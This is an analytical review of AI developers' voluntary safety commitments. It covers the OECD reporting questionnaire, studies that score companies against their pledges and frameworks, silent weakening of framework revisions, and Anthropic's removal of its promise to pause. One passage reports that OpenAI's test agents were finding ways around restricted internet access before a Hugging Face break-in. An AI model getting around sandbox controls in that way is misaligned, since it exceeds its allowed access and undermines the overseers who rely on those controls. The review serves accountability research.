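The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It presented the new version as streamlined to make participation easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). This helps more organisations take part, but it also moves the focus further from the few developers whose models pose the most severe risks.

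The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Organisations state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role. They answer using tick-boxes, which make the answers easier to count, and text boxes, where they can explain how a practice works.

Several of the new or revised questions are closer to engineering work than the old ones:

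- Thresholds: How does the organisation decide when a severe risk is unreasonable? The OECD gives capability thresholds of the kind described at Seoul as one example.
- Release decisions: Who can approve a deployment, on what evidence, and with which safeguards in place?
- Test environments: Does the organisation isolate its tests from outside networks or restrict them to approved websites?
- Agents: Does it limit which tools an agent can use, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor the agent and log what it does?
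- Public documentation: Does the organisation update its reports at or before major releases, or on some other schedule?
- Incidents: How does it keep records, and when must staff tell senior leaders or outsiders?

The question on release decisions is the most valuable. An organisation that answers it fully has to name the decision-maker, the evidence and the conditions for release, which together show whether a bad test result can stop a launch. In the first version of the questionnaire, the OECD asked only how testing informed the organisation's response to risks.

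The question on test environments covers a control that failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could truthfully have ticked a box for restricted internet access in May, when its agents were already finding ways around the restrictions, because the box would record only that the control existed, not whether it worked.

The public documentation question has a similar weakness. A company that ticks the box for publishing reports at or before major releases still decides which releases are major. If this version of the questionnaire had existed in March 2025, Google could have ticked that box and still left Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, on the grounds that an experimental release wasn't a major one.

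Tick-boxes are also likely to make reports look better than before, because ticking "monitoring" is quicker and takes less knowledge of how a company monitors agents than writing two paragraphs about it. The OECD reduced this risk by requiring written explanations for many answers and by including "Not currently implemented" among the options for agent controls, but it doesn't check the ticks or the explanations.

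### What companies reported about agents

The OECD published its first findings from the new version in late 2026. *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September and presents them as evidence of how organisations put their commitments into practice, though they are more safely treated as evidence of what organisations are willing to claim in public.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* gives the figures on agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy them, for purposes that include customer service, legal research and healthcare. Of those 26:

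- 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 described how they deal with agents in managing risks over a system's life.
- 8 described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data, memory and other systems that an agent can reach.

Six organisations, or nearly a quarter, were therefore using or building agents without reporting any specific way to identify the risks. They may rely on general procedures, and some may use agents only for minor tasks. But organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average, so the share elsewhere could well be higher.

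The third figure is more worrying, because what an agent can do depends heavily on what its operator connects it to. A model that seems harmless in a chat window could delete records or send money if someone gives it the necessary passwords. Assessing the model alone would miss this risk. Assessing its connections as well doesn't require a large safety team. One organisation with fewer than ten employees reported checking which connections and tools each AI product can reach, and what the product could do without human action.

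These counts would have been much harder to produce from the first version, where companies answered in free text and the OECD did not ask about agents directly. They also give the OECD a baseline. If the same organisations file again in 2027, readers can see how many of them report whole-system assessments that year. Changes in the total could mislead, because the mix of organisations changes from year to year.

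### The missing link between risks and safeguards

In *Unmitigated?*, a study dated October 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues welcomed the new version's structured questions, separate roles and questions on agents. But they objected that the OECD still doesn't ask organisations to disclose which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any specific risk.

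A developer might tick the boxes for red-teaming, outside testing and capability thresholds, and write elsewhere that it considers biological weapons and cyberattacks. A reader can't tell from this whether the outside testers looked at both dangers or only at cyberattacks. If the developer later dropped its biology tests but kept testing for hacking, it could still tick the same boxes.

Saeri and colleagues base their concern partly on a wider study, in which they searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 types of AI risk. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. In an exploratory analysis, they found that 71 of the 100 reported some kind of safeguard but rarely tied it to a specific risk.

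Companies also tended to mention familiar dangers. In the sample, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange at the time of sampling. Both have written about misalignment at length, so the low figure doesn't describe the developers closest to the frontier. The study also measured what companies said publicly, and a company may manage a risk it never mentions.

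The criticism of version 2.0 is mostly fair, although the OECD does invite organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. A careful company could use its answer to match each danger with a test and a safeguard. But answering is optional, and companies gave general answers to open questions in the first round.

Models for a stricter format already exist. Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which an organisation lists every control and justifies including or omitting it. For a frontier developer, the equivalent could be a table with one row for each severe risk, giving the test, the latest result, the safeguard and the person responsible. Most of that information should already be in the developer's system cards and safety framework. A small company that only uses someone else's model would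 need a much shorter version, perhaps two or three rows, because a long form could discourage the organisations that version 2.0 was meant to attract.

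## Scoring companies against their pledges

The OECD publishes companies' reports on the G7 code but doesn't grade them. Several groups of researchers have graded companies on similar promises. They had to decide what would count as keeping a promise as vague as "empowering trust and safety teams", and how to treat a company that publishes nothing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to score companies against their pledges. It covers the 16 companies that made the White House pledges, which share much of their wording with the G7 code. Ten of those companies also signed at Seoul. The scores are based only on evidence the companies themselves had published, collected up to 31 December 2024.

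### Turning a pledge into yes-or-no questions

The White House did not specify what a company had to do to satisfy any of its eight pledges, so Wang and colleagues cut the text into 30 short extracts and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company got one point each time its published documents showed that it did what an extract described.

Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls 76% substantial agreement, though two people guessing would agree about half the time on questions like these. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges.

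The pledge on red-teaming became three questions:

1. Does the company red-team its own models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns?
2. Does it also bring in independent experts?
3. Does the testing cover all the dangers the White House listed? These were biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.

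Amazon scored 33% on this pledge. It got the first point because it described how its staff red-team its models by hand. It missed the second because the researchers found no evidence of outside red-teaming, and the third because they found no sign of tests for self-copying or tool use.

Adobe scored zero, although it red-teams its image generator, Firefly. It had not made clear which risks its staff looked for, and the researchers did not count its bug bounty as an organised red-teaming programme.

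Anthropic got all three points. The researchers' short explanation for the third mentions weapons, national security, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-copying. Amazon lost the same point over gaps in those two areas. Anthropic had reported tests of autonomous replication elsewhere, so the point may be deserved, but a stricter scorer could have withheld it and cut Anthropic's score on this pledge by a third.

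Seven of the 16 companies got the first point, eight got the second, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the third. The average score was 35%.

### Results on the eight pledges

The companies' overall scores averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had made the pledges only five months before the cut-off, while the others had made theirs at least 15 months before it.

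| Pledge | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weight security differ because the researchers report the score of Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. They name it among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives the 17% average in their summary, but their detailed table gives it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Weight security comes last with either figure.

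The 92% average for marking content is too high because companies that made no audio or image models got all four points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The 84% average for the eight companies that did make such models is more believable because it roughly matches the 2025 count of image generators for companies that built their own models.

The overall score also depends on how many questions the researchers divided each pledge into. Public reporting has seven questions and model weight security has three, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much. If all eight pledges counted equally, the average would fall from 53% to 49%.

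Some points were much easier to earn than others. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model, but the researchers decided this did not improve the public's understanding.

The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

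### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The six highest scores went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The scores are weak evidence that membership helped, though it could have, since the Forum publishes guidance intended partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership could earn a company one point on each of two questions, one about sharing information with other companies and one about belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two questions, the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

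The kind of company that joined probably matters more. The White House wrote its pledges for developers of the most powerful models, and the Forum's members are large developers of such models. Some of the other companies largely don't develop models, so a pledge to protect model weights made little sense for them.

The Forum's members were also among the first seven companies to make the pledges, in July 2023. Inflection, the only one of the seven that wasn't a member by the time of the study, scored 37%, which is closer to the 45% average of the companies that made them in September. One company is too few to separate the effect of joining the Forum from that of committing early, or from whatever led these companies to do both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the pledges better.

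The pattern also disappears on a different measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers annually on how open they are about their models, gave its highest score, 95 out of 100, to IBM. IBM was not one of the Forum's six members in the earlier study, and those members finished in the middle. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. Business customers may ask for details that the public doesn't, so who a company sells to may affect its score more than which industry body it joins.

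For similar reasons, a high score doesn't show that the White House pledges changed anything. The researchers searched for actions companies had taken since the start of 2023, six months before the first companies made the pledges. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, but it had started its bug bounty before making the pledge.

### Scoring the promises in safety frameworks

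Stelling and colleagues assessed how much companies had promised rather than what they had done. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, to score the twelve safety frameworks published by signatories of the Seoul commitments.

Each criterion, such as whether a company states the most risk it will accept, has a scale from 0 to 100%. A framework gets 10% for barely mentioning a practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording also matters, so a company that says it "will" pause development scores higher than one that says it "may consider" pausing.

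Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Highest score | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
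| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The 54% is the most useful number in the study because it counters the objection that AI is too new for stronger promises. Companies could improve a lot by copying each other, especially in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Banks have had risk executives and internal auditors for years, and AI developers could appoint them without any scientific breakthrough.

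In risk analysis, by contrast, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, so a developer that wanted to do much better would have to work out new methods.

The 54% may be slightly too high because it uses the highest of twelve judgements on each of 65 criteria, so a single overly generous score can raise it. It also doesn't prove that one company could carry out all these practices together.

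The low scores also need careful reading, because the researchers call their criteria aspirational and chose industries with decades of practice as the standard. Anthropic's score of 34% means that the text of its framework covers about a third of what these researchers would like to see. It does not mean that Anthropic's models are 34% safe, or that the company does a third of what it should.

A high score also doesn't mean that a promise is a good one. The researchers checked whether companies described a process, but couldn't tell whether it would work. Similar promises can also differ widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison of frameworks, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's framework covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anyone checking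 only whether a company had defined severe harm would give both companies credit, although xAI's definition includes much smaller disasters.

### Evidence of conduct and content of promises

Percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly. Cohere's 43% on the White House pledges measures what it had shown it was doing, while the 8% on its framework measures how much it had promised to do about severe risks. The lower score therefore does not mean that Cohere got worse.

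A company that red-teams every model and publishes the results, but never promises to continue, could score well in the first study and badly in the second. Stelling and colleagues excluded system cards and research papers because these may record something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described a form of open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but it might have stopped since, so the researchers did not want to credit such work if the current framework left it out.

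xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. It received its 16% score for what it wrote, whether or not it followed through.

This focus on wording also changes the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta gained points for describing specific threats in detail, and Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

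Of the eight companies that both studies scored, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked in the top two each time and Cohere ranked last. OpenAI and Anthropic may really be the most careful of the eight, and Cohere the least. But both studies give higher scores for detailed documents, and a company with many policy staff can write more of them.

### Later scores

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered material on nine companies under 37 headings, including test results, whistleblowing and public policy, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

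The table compares the three scorings for companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | White House pledges, evidence to December 2024 | Safety framework, study of December 2025 | Safety index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
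| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

Of the other four companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts' comments are more informative than the grades. The experts found that no company had run a trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it would help people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

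The survey may have affected the grades. The five companies that answered it took the top five places, while xAI, which did not answer for the first time, fell from fourth to seventh. Answering gives the experts evidence they can't find elsewhere, and is itself one of the 37 headings. But more careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

xAI's fall had other causes too, since the experts cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including minors. Smaller movements, such as OpenAI's from C+ to C, are harder to interpret. Since the previous edition the institute had added two headings, on real-world safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel.

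The transparency index has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains that the researchers had updated their questions for the first time since 2023. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI scored only 14. The new companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, though the new questions may account for some of it.

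### What a company's silence can mean

All of these scores rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so researchers have to decide how to score missing information. Wang and colleagues gave no points for it. Anthropic lost a point on weight security because it described its tools for managing access but didn't specifically state that it restricted access to model weights. Few people would conclude from this that access was unrestricted, and Anthropic could have gained the point by publishing one more sentence, without changing its security.

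The Future of Life Institute had the same lack of information and chose not to score the protection of weights. This avoids faulting a company that may have good protections it hasn't disclosed. But giving zero for missing information pushes companies to publish, and for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company had published enough to get the point. Both choices are defensible, as long as the 17% isn't read as a measure of how well companies protect their models.

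A missing policy can also be a poor guide to what a company does. In its survey answers, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. After the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later, it notified both Hugging Face and the EU authorities, though the law probably required it to notify the authorities. A low score for the missing policy would have been fair, but it would not have predicted these notifications.

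Companies' own accounts of their compliance don't solve the problem. Meta said it had kept its pledge to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

Product tests are better evidence where they are possible. Meta got full marks for marking AI-generated content, but Indicator's March 2026 audit found that Meta's AI tool did not appear to add C2PA records to images. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Meta may have been using a hidden watermark instead, and the audit came more than a year after the scoring.

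Wang and colleagues want governments to write pledges that are easier to score. Each pledge would state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and would apply only to the kinds of company it suits. Companies would also publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they had done for each pledge and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, though the researchers stress that the page doesn't prove the company has met them. Asking what companies would have done anyway is the most valuable part of the proposal because none of the existing scores measure this, but it is also the question companies have most reason to answer in their own favor.

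Any score also goes out of date quickly. The White House study covers a period before most of the Seoul signatories had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and by the end of April 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all issued newer versions of their frameworks. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, updated its own framework ratings in July 2026.

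## When companies rewrite their own commitments

Scores go out of date because companies keep replacing the documents on which the scores are based. The Seoul commitments allow companies to make these changes as the science develops, as long as they explain them publicly.

A company can explain at length why it changed its commitments without listing the promises it dropped. Readers then have to find those promises by comparing two long documents line by line.

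### The silent revision rate

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined the twelve developers that have published a safety framework. Five had issued only one labelled version. For the other seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded 710 instances of a commitment, meaning any statement in which a company binds itself, however weakly, to a practice.

Zhu looked for each of the older version's commitments in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. Zhu treated a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a test result.

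Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement, and put each material change into one of three groups:

- Announced: someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change.
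- Silent: the account doesn't identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The rate of silent changes is 31% by the lenient measure and 67% by the strict measure, which also counts partly announced changes.

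In one of the silent changes, Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. The list's only entry was sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic only partly announced another change. It told readers about a new schedule of reports, but not that a fourfold rise in effective compute would no longer trigger a full assessment.

Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic also removed its promise to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them well enough by other means, and its announcement doesn't mention deletion. Zhu first classed this change as partly announced, then reclassed it as announced because Anthropic had explained in general terms that it was giving up unilateral commitments it considered unrealistic.

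### Results for seven developers

The table covers the eight revisions for which the company published some account.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
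| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Zhu found no explanation of any of them. In June 2026, for example, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. xAI broke the Seoul promise to explain changes in public more clearly than any other company in the study.

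Companies were open about some important changes, but others were easy to miss. Meta reported in its change log that its response to a model in the "high" risk category had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. By 2025 it had replaced this with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, a change it did not mention in any of the 12 entries in its change log. Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement, but it had removed the example of a doubling in speed and the 2020–2024 baseline from a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

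Companies also replaced nine files without giving them new version numbers. Most of these edits were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had narrowed its whole framework to models that exceed the frontier. The framework had previously also covered models that match the frontier, as the Seoul commitments do.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments; including them lowers the share to just under half. The 75% also counts 54 mixed changes as weakenings, although they strengthened the commitment in another way. Excluding these mixed changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

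Companies were about as likely to mention weakening a commitment as strengthening one, but they were more likely to be vague about a weakening. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were made silently. On the strict measure, the figures were 70% and 52%.

### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the checking, and no person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models checked a sample of 50. Anthropic makes all three models, and the study includes its policy. Models from the same family may also make the same mistakes, which repeating the coding would not reveal.

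The models' ratings closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but matched much less on how fully the company had announced it. On that question, the two models that checked the sample scored about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

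Zhu's checks also lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though it depends on how finely one divides the text. It falls to 49% if each section of a framework counts as one unit. Nobody has done the same count for standards in other industries, so it isn't clear whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

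One simple remedy is to publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked, as Anthropic has done for most revisions since May 2025. Zhu found that the redline for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written notes didn't fully identify two of them. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. So much of that text was new that a redline might have been unreadable, and a list of dropped and weakened promises would have helped more. Zhu wants such a list to be mandatory, in addition to the justification that some laws already require.

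### Is this decoupling?

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in change logs. One is that the people who write them record the changes they intended and overlook the rest, but that wouldn't explain why the gaps favour the company. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation displays a policy that its work doesn't follow. This would better explain why companies are clearer about what they add than about what they loosen. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people writing change logs may be keener on the new measures.

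This is limited evidence of decoupling, because Zhu compared documents with each other. The results show that a company's account of its policy can be more flattering than the policy itself, but they don't show whether engineers follow either one.

There is more direct evidence from Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short by October 2024:

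- It finished one set of evaluations three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, which is plausible given how small the lapses were. In the next version, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It said that rushed testing had been of lower quality and that the science could not support a precise margin.

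Both reasons may be sound, but a company whose practice falls short of its policy can close the gap by changing either one. Anyone who later compared Anthropic's work with its current policy would not have found these gaps, because the policy no longer contained the old requirements. Frequent rewriting can therefore hide decoupling from outsiders even when the company admits each lapse, as Anthropic did here.

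### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important rewrite so far, on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, and had said that the policy helped satisfy the company's Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such promise and does not mention Seoul. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It kept its existing protections in the first group but put much of what it had expected to need for more dangerous models in the second, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights.

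It also added two kinds of document, risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals and states that they are not hard commitments.

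| Situation | Seoul undertaking IV | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Take interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of similar models until security is adequate | Publish a risk report and explain the decision |
| A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | No exception | A footnote allows Anthropic to lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
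| Anthropic has a clear lead | No special rule | No special rule | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | No special rule | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

The two promises to delay in version 3.0 apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which at the time meant models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. They also don't cover the most worrying situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises to make an effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

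Anthropic largely kept the Seoul promise to explain changes. It published a detailed account of its reasons, although Zhu found that the account didn't identify a third of the changes. Version 3.0 is much harder to reconcile with undertaking IV's promise not to develop or deploy, which the UK government had presented as one of the summit's main results. The signatories made no exception to that promise for competition.

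Anthropic could reply that the signatories allowed their approaches to evolve, but the signatories linked that flexibility to the state of the science, while Anthropic's main reasons concern competitors and governments. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so Anthropic could define intolerable risk as the danger its model adds to what rivals have already created. That threshold would rise whenever a competitor released something dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance. On a plain reading, Anthropic no longer has the policy that undertaking IV calls for, at least for its most dangerous future models. No official body is responsible for deciding whether that is a breach.

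### Anthropic's reasons

The central argument is that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three more practical reasons:

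- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
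- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards. RAND considers its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also credits the old policy with some successes. Having to meet its own standard pushed Anthropic to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

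That record complicates the case for the change. Anthropic found the old policy useful inside the company because it made safeguards a condition of launching a model, so a team that missed a requirement could hold up a product. The roadmap is meant to create the same pressure, but a team that misses one of its public goals faces embarrassment rather than a delayed launch.

### GovAI's analysis

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is the most careful outside assessment of the new policy. They work at GovAI but wrote in their own names. They were rather negative about the policy at first and became more positive as they studied it.

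They point out that the old promise was never unconditional. From version 2.0, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In their view, version 3.0 has Anthropic begin with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it began with strong safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow.

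This matters because Anthropic would have had to invoke and defend an exception to proceed under the old policy, whereas it can now proceed unless the evidence shows that one of the new policy's two conditions for delay applies. Anthropic may often lack enough information about its rivals to tell whether one does. The new policy partly makes up for this by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

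Williams and Freund think Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway. They also describe the company's perverse incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather Anthropic state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also value its reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer published in that form.

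They still worry that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They argue that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its roadmap or board approval before releasing especially capable models. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

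Anthropic's decisions that February show why the perverse incentive matters. Its old policy had a threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The practical loss was probably small, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its models, which covered much of what the threshold would have required. But limits offer little reassurance if a company removes them just as its models approach them.

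### What the critics object to

Many people had understood the pause as a binding promise. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them, and some now trust its other commitments less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause.

The critics have a strong case on this point. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, because a company with nothing to lose would probably stop anyway. If the company can withdraw the promise once it sees how much stopping would hurt, employees, investors and governments shouldn't have relied on it. The footnote is a partial defence, but Anthropic put the promise in the policy's opening sentence and the exception near the end.

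The criticism grew in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (*AISN #86*, 2026).

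The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. A group this broad can agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict without agreeing on which should change. The statement also singles out Anthropic, which publishes more about its risks than most of its competitors do. Publishing more doesn't answer the complaint about the promise, but it would be bad if other developers concluded that making no promise was safer.

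### Further revisions in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs these changes, some of which strengthened the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. METR's October review of one section of the August report went further than the policy required, since version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model.

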